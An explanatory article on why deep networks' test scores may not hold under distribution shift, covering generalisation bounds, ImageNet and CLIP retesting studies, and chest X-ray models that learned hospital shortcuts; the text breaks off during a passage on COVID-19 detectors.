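# Deep learning and the limits of pattern recognition as a basis for autonomous decisions

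## How a network learns from examples and what its test score promises

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out the rules it should follow. The program is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations controlled by many adjustable numbers, and it is called deep when the calculations form many layers. Such networks transcribe speech, sort photographs, read medical scans and detect pedestrians in a car's camera view. In most uses a person decides what to do with the output, but in some cars and weapons it leads directly to an autonomous decision, meaning an action that a machine selects and carries out without a person approving that particular action. Whether recognition is a sound basis for such decisions depends on what a network learns in training and how much anyone can conclude from a good test result.

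The basic method dates back to 1957, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. The machine read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors and sorted it into one of two classes. Whenever it got an image wrong, it adjusted its coefficients slightly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a textbook that recounts this history, argues that machine learning remains surprisingly close to the pattern classification of the 1960s, and that much of the progress since has come from finding new ways to turn problems into pattern classification. The book predates the widespread use of general-purpose chatbots, but its description has held up reasonably well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents learning from labelled examples as the foundation of the field.

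### Training

A phone's microphone takes roughly 44,000 measurements of sound a second, and nobody knows how to write a rule that determines from those numbers whether someone has just said "Hey Siri". But people can easily hear the phrase, so they can label recordings. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses this example to explain the usual approach to such tasks, in which engineers write a flexible program with many adjustable parameters and use a learning algorithm to find the settings that best reproduce the labels.

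LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the field's pioneers, set out the steps in a review article called *Deep learning*. Suppose the task is to tell houses, cars, people and pets apart. Engineers collect a large set of images and label each with its category. The network takes in an image and produces a score for each category. A loss function then measures how far the scores are from the right answer. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. For every parameter, or weight, the algorithm calculates whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The list of those slopes is the gradient, and the algorithm moves all the weights a small step against it:

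new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

This method, called gradient descent, in practice works on a few examples at a time and repeats the step until the average loss stops falling. It finds the slopes for weights deep inside the network by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, which is called backpropagation. A typical system in 2015 could have hundreds of millions of weights and be trained on as many labelled examples.

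The layers matter because they build up features. In an image network, the first layer typically responds to edges at particular places and angles, the next to small arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of objects and then to whole objects. This lets a network distinguish a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf, from a white wolf in the same pose, although the two images may be nearly identical pixel by pixel. LeCun and his co-authors stress that the network learns these features through training rather than having engineers design them.

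Gradient descent favours any feature that lowers the loss on the training images, whether or not it has to do with the task. A feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about is called a shortcut. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an anecdote about a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on further images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because it had learned to recognise the one texture the engine used for every roadside.

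### The held-out test

A high score on the training examples shows little about how a network will handle new inputs, since a program could get all of those examples right by storing the answers in a table. Engineers therefore set aside a test set of examples that are not used in training. A network that does well on the test set generalises, meaning it gives correct answers for inputs it was not trained on. One that scores high on the training examples but low on the test set has overfitted.

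To say what a test score measures, one needs the idea of a distribution. Let P stand for the range of situations that produce the examples and the frequency of each: which objects appear, in what light, from what angle, with which labels. The training distribution is the P behind the training examples. The risk of a classifier f under P is its average loss over everything P could produce:

R(f; P) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], for pairs (x, y) from P

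Here x is the input, y its true label and L the loss. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of a mistake. Nobody can observe the risk directly, because nobody has all of P. The error rate on a test set estimates it from a sample, as a poll estimates an election result.

The estimate comes with a guarantee. Write R for the true error rate and R̂ for the rate measured on n independent test examples from P. Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963, limits the probability that the two differ by t or more. In the form that Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) derive in lecture notes at Georgia Tech, it reads:

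Pr( |R̂ − R| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 examples, t is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136, so at 95% confidence the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples. Many popular benchmarks have test sets of 10,000 examples, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*.

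The inequality holds for any classifier, however many weights it has, and for any P, however complicated. Guarantees based on the training data alone are much weaker for deep networks, so practitioners have to rely on testing. According to the same textbook chapter, those guarantees would require perhaps trillions of examples, while networks often do well with thousands.

The inequality holds only if engineers fix the classifier before they look at the test set. If they try 20 classifiers on the same test set, each with a 5% chance of a misleading score, the chance of at least one misleading score could be as high as 20 × 5% = 100%, so the inequality no longer gives a guarantee for the group as a whole. Choosing the next design based on the last test score increases the risk further. A fresh test set solves both problems. The inequality also requires the test examples to come from the same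 P as the inputs in use, which is harder to ensure.

### When the inputs come from somewhere else

If the inputs in use come from another distribution, Q, Hoeffding's inequality puts no limit on the risk under Q. It only bounds how far an average of many independent draws from P is likely to be from the mean under P. Even ten million test examples from P, enough to estimate the risk under P to within a twentieth of a percentage point, would not bound the risk under Q.

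Most research nonetheless assumes that training, testing and use all involve data from the same distribution. A difference between P and Q is called a distribution shift, and there are three main kinds.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. It occurs when a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs is used on cartoons. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes another case, in which a start-up was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The start-up used students as the healthy group because healthy older men were hard to recruit. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking, but it would have been no use with real patients.

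Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, P(y), while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. It can make a recogniser's alarms much less reliable without changing its accuracy. An imaginary recogniser flags 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles, so it is 95% accurate whatever the mix of vehicles. On a test set that is half tanks, 95% of its alarms are correct. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, 10,000 vehicles produce 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of the alarms are correct.

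Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean, which changes P(y | x), the probability of a label given an input. For example, the word for a soft drink differs between regions of the United States, and doctors revise the criteria for mental illnesses. This kind of shift is hard to notice because the inputs may look exactly as they did before.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), divides the subject differently. It distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift, which includes inputs of a class that was absent from training, such as a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. A plain two-class network will label the fox as a cat or a dog because it has no third answer. The fox is an out-of-distribution input, one that differs from the training data in kind or circumstances.

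### A detector by day and by night

A small invented example shows how far a sound test can mislead. A detector gives the right answer 98% of the time by day and 60% of the time by night. Its makers test it on 10,000 images, of which 5% show night scenes. The expected score is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

and Hoeffding's inequality puts the true accuracy under test conditions between about 94.7% and 97.5%. A customer then uses the detector at night half the time:

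0.50 × 98% + 0.50 × 60% = 79%

The error rate has risen from 3.9% to 21%, more than five times as high, only because the mix of inputs changed. The detector is the same, and the test was done correctly. The new accuracy of 79% is an average over day and night that describes neither. It is too high for night, when 40% of the answers are wrong.

In this case the makers could have found the problem in their own data. The 500 night images would contain about 200 errors, more than the 190 or so among the 9,500 day images, and a separate night score would have a margin of error of about six points either way. They could also have predicted the customer's 79% by multiplying the weight of each night image by ten (0.50 / 0.05) and that of each day image by about half. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes this kind of reweighting as a correction for covariate shift, and notes that it works only if every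 situation in use had some chance of appearing in the earlier data. If the test set had no night images, the test score would be 98%, and reweighting could not correct it because the weight for night would be infinite (0.50 / 0).

### What theory can still guarantee

Some guarantee is possible if one assumes something about how the two distributions relate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known version. They call the distribution behind the training data the source, S, and the one in use the target, T. For a classifier h that answers yes or no and belongs to a family of possible classifiers,

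εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The error on the target is at most the sum of the error on the source, a term for how much their inputs differ, and a term for how much the two tasks disagree.

The divergence d measures only differences that could matter to this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree with each other on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs, is ½ d. The term λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both source and target, and training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good one for the target.

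The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, it is at most the sum of the two classifiers' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The result is useful in practice because engineers can estimate the divergence without any labels from the target. They train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. With finite samples the bound gains a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow. Measuring λ, however, takes labelled examples from the target, which are usually missing. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that even a divergence of zero does not guarantee a low error on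 the target. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped in the target, the inputs would be unchanged and d would be zero. But any classifier's error rates on the source and target would then add up to 1, so λ would be 1 and the bound would allow any error.

The bound is loose when applied to the detector, treated as a yes-or-no classifier. The share of night images rises by 45 points between test and use. A family of networks rich enough to tell night from day will contain two whose outputs differ on nearly all night images and almost no day images, so ½ d is about 0.45. The bound is then 0.039 + 0.45 + λ, or at least 49%, which is a poor forecast of the true error of 21%. A large divergence is a good reason to distrust the old score, but measuring a new one requires labelled night images.

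### From a label to an action

A machine that acts on a network's labels usually works in five stages. Sensors such as cameras or radar measure the surroundings (sense). A network labels what they detect and gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1 (classify). Other software estimates what the labelled objects will do next (predict), selects a response (choose) and sends commands to the brakes, the steering or the weapon (act). Each stage uses the output of the previous one without checking it, so if the classifier labels a crouching child as a plastic bag, the software will predict the movement of a bag.

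The arrangement predates deep learning. Hardt and Recht recount that during the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on plans for an anti-aircraft system that would use statistics to predict the motion of enemy planes. The arrangement also has harmless forms. When a driver asks a phone for directions to a coffee shop, one model detects the wake word, another transcribes the request, and an app offers routes with predicted travel times. The driver picks a route or ignores them all.

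Like that driver, a person usually stands between the choice and the action. If the machine must wait for approval, its output is advice, and someone can notice a wrong label before the machine acts. Other systems go ahead unless a supervisor stops them, so the supervisor has to see an error in time to prevent it. In others, people only set the operating domain beforehand (the places, weather, speeds or targets the system is intended for) and take no further part. A decision that doesn't need prior approval is autonomous, whether or not anyone is watching.

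Acting on predictions can also cause a shift in the data. *Dive into Deep Learning* imagines a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts approving loans on that basis, all the applicants wear Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment. An enemy who works out which features a weapon's recogniser responds to has a much stronger motive to change them than a loan applicant does.

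How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake, which an ordinary test score doesn't measure because it counts every error equally. When a photo search for "dog" returns a picture of a wolf, the user scrolls past it. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian may kill her, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. If an autonomous weapon fires at the wrong vehicle, the shot cannot be undone.

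Let p be the probability that the network's label is right, F the harm from acting when it is wrong, and M the harm from failing to act when it is right. Acting has the lower expected harm when p is greater than F / (F + M). If missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake at any probability above 1%. If hitting a civilian vehicle is 99 times as bad as letting a tank go, the weapon should hold fire below 99%. Both thresholds are near the ends of the scale, where a small error in p can reverse the decision. The machine's only estimate of p is the network's confidence score, which may be badly wrong on inputs unlike the training data.

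## Image classifiers retested on new photographs

For about a decade, computer vision researchers measured progress on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet covers 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has much smaller images in ten categories. Because researchers tuned their networks against the same test images year after year, nobody could be sure that the rising scores would hold for new photographs.

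### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked the scores by building new test sets with the original procedure. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the photo site Flickr in about the same years as the original images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each saw a grid of 48 candidate images for one category and selected those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is the image's selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original ImageNet images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for those too. They then picked ten new images per category, matching the spread of selection frequencies in the original images, to form a test set of 10,000 images called ImageNetV2.

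For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original dataset came from, and two graduate students labelled them. An earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), reported a drop in accuracy on about 2,000 new images of this kind.

Every network did worse on the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table gives some examples. An answer counts as correct only if the network's first guess matches the label.

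| Network | Collection | Original test | New test | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the original test) | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| PyramidNet (best on the original test) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |

Recht and his co-authors estimated that the loss of accuracy on ImageNet was equivalent to roughly five years of progress. The loss is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one percentage point.

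### Why the ranking survived

If the networks had merely adapted to the old test images, the newest ones, which came out of the most rounds of tuning, should have gained little on new images. The opposite happened. Across the ImageNet networks, the new accuracy followed the old one closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10, it corresponded to 1.69 points, and a newer network led an older one by 3.6 points on the original images and 7.8 on the new ones. Reusing the test sets for years had therefore done little visible harm, although the experiment could not rule out an effect that lowered every network's new score by the same amount.

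Distribution shift therefore remained the most likely explanation, and the team could produce it deliberately. They assembled two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, using images that more of the workers had selected. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the set with an average selection frequency of 73%, 3.2 points lower for the set at 85%, and 2.1 points higher for the set at 93%. The researchers had reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels.

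Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order stays the same. Give each image a difficulty τ and each network a skill s, and let the probability of a right answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a network's accuracy is

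Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Suppose σ is 0.75 and two networks have skills of 1 and 0.5. On a test with μ = 0, they score 78.8% and 65.5%. On a harder test with μ = 0.4, they score 68.4% and 53.2%. Both scores fall by more than ten points, the weaker network's by slightly more, and the stronger network still leads. The researchers present this as an illustration and don't claim it is the true mechanism. It depends on the same images being hard for every network.

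An engineer could therefore have used the old test to pick the better of two networks. But deciding whether a network is reliable enough to act on requires knowing its error rate, which for the best ImageNet network was 17% on the old images and 28% on the new ones.

### How much of the fall was real

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that noise in the workers' votes made the new test harder than intended. The paper compares the matching to an experiment with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and one fair. Each coin is flipped ten times, and only the fair coins that came up heads every time are kept. Their results match those of the rigged coins, but in later flips they will land heads only half the time. Similarly, some of the Flickr candidates reached a high selection frequency by luck.

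When Engstrom and his co-authors showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Their correction for the bias explained all but 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the fall to photographs that show several objects, where a network may name one object and the label another. Wrong labels also contribute. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 networks on ImageNetV2 and found that 67% of the images they all got wrong were mislabelled.

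These corrections make the networks look better but cast doubt on the test procedure. A careful team with full documentation tried and failed to draw new images from the same distribution P, and most of the drop in accuracy came from a difference in the images that nobody had noticed. The maker of a car or a weapon usually has far less control over how closely the test conditions match those in use.

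### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line pattern turned out to be common. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on several kinds of images. In many cases, a network's accuracy on the ordinary test predicted its accuracy on shifted data almost perfectly. For ImageNetV2, after a rescaling that stretches the ends of the accuracy scale, the fitted line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks, and changing a network's size, training time or number of training images mostly moved it along the line.

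The bound of Ben-David and his co-authors doesn't predict this, since it allows any pattern at all within its limit.

Since a better network usually does better everywhere, a high score on shifted data doesn't show that a network copes unusually well with the shift. Taori and his co-authors therefore measure effective robustness, the height of a network above the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

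Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. The paper gives the example of one network that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. If the ImageNetV2 line applied, it would predict 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for the first network and 79.7% for the second. The first network's effective robustness is then 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points. The second's is 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points, although it classifies more of the shifted images correctly.

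By this measure, most techniques for making networks robust did not help on natural photographs. Only training on much larger and more varied collections helped, and in 2020 the benefit was small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Another network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

### Where the line breaks

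Tissue slides from different hospitals show no linear relationship between accuracy on the original test and accuracy on new images. In the Camelyon17 collection, networks must decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on slides like those in training scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from a hospital absent from the training data. The hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. One network may depend on colours that the new stain changes while another does not, and the original test does not reveal this difference, so its score would not have helped an engineer pick the better network.

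Adding noise independently to each pixel also weakens the pattern. When Miller and his co-authors did this to CIFAR-10 images, R² dropped to 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they used noise in which pixels varied together as they do in the photographs.

The way a test set's images are chosen can also bend the line. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one particular network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. Taori and colleagues report that networks weaker than the ResNet-50 do barely better than guessing on ImageNet-A, while above that level each further percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. The theory also gives no reason to expect a line when an adversary who knows the networks chooses the change, as with deliberately perturbed inputs.

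### Odd poses and damaged pictures

ImageNetV2 was meant to match the original test set, but other test sets deliberately change the photographs while keeping categories that the networks know. For ObjectNet, published in 2019, crowd workers photographed household objects against random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. A chair might lie on its side on a bed. A person will usually still recognise it, but a network that has mostly seen upright chairs in living rooms must classify it without the usual setting. The networks in the Taori study scored well below their ordinary results on ObjectNet, and their scores on the two tests again fell along a line, with an R² of 0.95. Another researcher found errors in ObjectNet's labels, but a substantial drop remained after he accounted for them.

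ImageNet-C, also from 2019, consists of the original ImageNet test images altered by computer with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital faults such as heavy compression, at five levels of strength. Engineers can produce such images in any quantity, but Taori and his co-authors found them a poor substitute for real photographs. Across the networks that used some robustness technique or extra data, effective robustness to artificial damage had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A network that copes well with simulated damage may therefore perform no better on new photographs.

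### CLIP and pictures from the web

The first large gains on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet came in 2021 from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. One network in CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training moves the two lists closer together when the image and text belong together, and further apart when they don't. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and returns the best match, so it can classify ImageNet photographs without any training on ImageNet's labels.

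Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet networks lost 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lost about 6. One version of CLIP scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2. The trend among ordinary networks predicts about 50% on ImageNetV2, and the difference of about 6 points is the model's effective robustness. The gain is much larger on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the same categories. That version gets 42% of the drawings right, while an ordinary network with a somewhat higher ImageNet score would be expected to get about 14%. It still has trouble with objects in odd poses, scoring 44% on ObjectNet, 19 points below its ImageNet score, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because ObjectNet shares only 113 categories with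 ImageNet.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, so Fang and his co-authors tested the possible causes separately. Size alone was an unlikely cause, since earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy without moving a network off the line. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on the images with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the images with ordinary labels. The network that learned from text stayed roughly on the usual line, scoring 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet. They also trained a network without any language model on 15 million varied web images, using labels that a simple word search had found in the captions. It performed about as well as a network trained on the same images by CLIP's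 method. They concluded that the variety of the training images was almost entirely responsible. In their view, text helps mainly because it lets engineers use varied web images without paying anyone to label them. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question.

### Had CLIP already seen the test?

Training on varied data might improve a network's test results by teaching it features that work in unfamiliar conditions, or by including images much like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found good reason to suspect the second explanation. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with text, and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings. ImageNet's training images contained near-duplicates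 of only 0.04% of the drawings. A CLIP model trained on LAION images recognised about 35% of the drawings with no close counterpart in its training data, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

They then trained CLIP again without the images that most closely resembled the test drawings. They started with about 200 million LAION images combined with ImageNet's training set. For each test drawing, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that resembled the drawing more closely. This removed 8.3 million images and, by this measure, made the drawings as unfamiliar to CLIP as they are to an ordinary ImageNet network. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 30 points above the 14% that the line predicts. Close resemblance therefore accounted for roughly a seventh of CLIP's lead.

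The result supports Fang's view that models learn something general from varied data, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge a limit. Deleting drawings of dogs that resembled the test images left drawings of cats, cars and chairs in the training data. CLIP may have combined what it had learned about drawings and about dogs. It remained unclear whether CLIP could recognise objects in a style absent from its training data, and such a style is hard to find when the data include hundreds of millions of web images.

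### Pictures unlike anything on the web

By 2026 ordinary photographs had become a poor way to find the limits of image classifiers. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reported that the best models beat the best human labeller on ImageNet overall once the labels allowed for several objects, though the human stayed slightly ahead on man-made objects. Guo used a new human relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 test images and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. All 66 of the ordinary networks he tested missed the same 1,892 images. Where the relabelling of these images was conclusive, 61% of the original labels were wrong. Only 204 of the 1,892 were correctly labelled photographs of a single object. Individual networks still make many more mistakes than that, but images that all of them miss are now rare, and a test made only of such images will largely measure bad labels.

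Another reason ImageNet-C had become a weaker test, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C*, is that the web images used to train models already include many blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs. The researchers designed six distortions that hardly ever occur online and applied them to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. The table shows a large network's accuracy on each distortion, averaged over five strengths. The network had learned from LAION images in the same way as CLIP and was then trained on ImageNet. The last column gives its accuracy after further training on images with the same distortions.

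| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Accuracy | After training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | shifts horizontal strips and colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | covers it with circles, squares and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | redraws it as bent vertical segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
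| Mosaic | rebuilds it from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The large gains in the last column show that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to recognise the object, but the network did not learn to use it until its training data included such pictures. Cars will not encounter mosaic distortions on the road, and the researchers made the strongest distortions severe enough to reduce either people or a typical network to guessing. The figures therefore don't predict performance in real use, but they show how far a near-perfect score can fall when a change is truly new to a network.

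General-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text or coordinates, have the same problem. Li and his co-authors also tested two from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and report that the distortions were a serious challenge for them too. Newer work describes similar weaknesses, though less precisely. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs, which most benchmarks still use, may do much worse on medical images, documents or scenes in unusual light. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models on naturally difficult images, calls for more robust image encoders, the part of such a model that turns a picture into numbers. Special training methods have not removed the need for varied data. A doctoral thesis, *Robust deep learning under distribution shift* (2026), says recent studies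 find that many methods meant to prepare networks for unseen conditions improve little on ordinary training.

People find the LAION-C pictures hard too. Li and colleagues had 19 volunteers classify them in a darkened laboratory, with two and a half seconds for each one. The best model roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did far better on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten networks on distorted images. But the models and the people tended to fail on different pictures. On a scale where 1 means two observers make mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 means their mistakes overlap only by chance, models and people scored between 0 and 0.4. A person supervising such a model therefore cannot safely predict which pictures it will get right from which ones look easy to her.

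## Chest X-ray models that learned to recognise the hospital

Unlike the photographs in ImageNet, which came from all over the web, a medical image comes from one hospital, with its own scanners, staff and patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how this affects networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They gathered 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

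The share of images showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Accuracy is a poor measure in such data, since a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right 99% of the time in Indiana. Medical researchers usually report the area under the curve, or AUC, instead. Take one random image with the disease, x⁺, and one without it, x⁻, and let s be the network's score:

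AUC = Pr( s(x⁺) > s(x⁻) ) + ½ Pr( s(x⁺) = s(x⁻) )

AUC is the area under a curve that plots, for each alarm threshold, the share of sick patients a network catches against the share of healthy ones it wrongly flags. An AUC of 1 means that every sick patient scores higher than every healthy one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because AUC only measures ranking, it doesn't show where to set the threshold or whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of disease.

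### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network did worse at the other hospital than at the one where it was trained. Neither had a significantly lower AUC in Indiana than at its training hospital, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a moderate drop might not have reached significance.

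The network trained on both hospitals scored an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, yet within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its advantage on the pooled images must therefore have come from ranking patients from different hospitals against each other. To test how well the hospital alone predicted pneumonia, Zech and his co-authors ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate and got an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

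A rough calculation reproduces the figure. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. In about 74% of pairs (0.92 × 0.80), the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH, so the ranking is right. In about another 25%, both patients are from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The total is 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86.

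This shortcut only works if a model can recognise the hospital from the image, which turned out to be easy. A network trained to do this correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

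To test whether the pneumonia networks used this information, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
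| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the pooled test, but every unbalanced network scored lower on the Indiana images than the balanced one. This is the study's best evidence that the networks relied on the hospital. It does not identify every cue they used, which Zech and colleagues name as the main limitation. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates came from labelling, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive even if the radiologist's report only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

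A doctor using the jointly trained network in Indiana would have received almost nothing but false alarms. At a threshold that caught about 95% of pneumonia cases, only 1.3% of its alarms there were correct, compared with 28% on the pooled images. Pneumonia was rarer in Indiana, which alone would have lowered the figure to about 3%. But the network also wrongly flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia there, compared with 29% in the pooled test.

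Training and using a network at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell every time which of the two an image came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department), so the scanner was again a clue to the diagnosis.

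### COVID-19 detectors

In the first months of the pandemic, many research groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system with the same kind of data. The positive images were 408 X-rays that volunteers had collected from scientific articles and websites. The 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the lettering, therefore separated the positive images from the negative ones perfectly.

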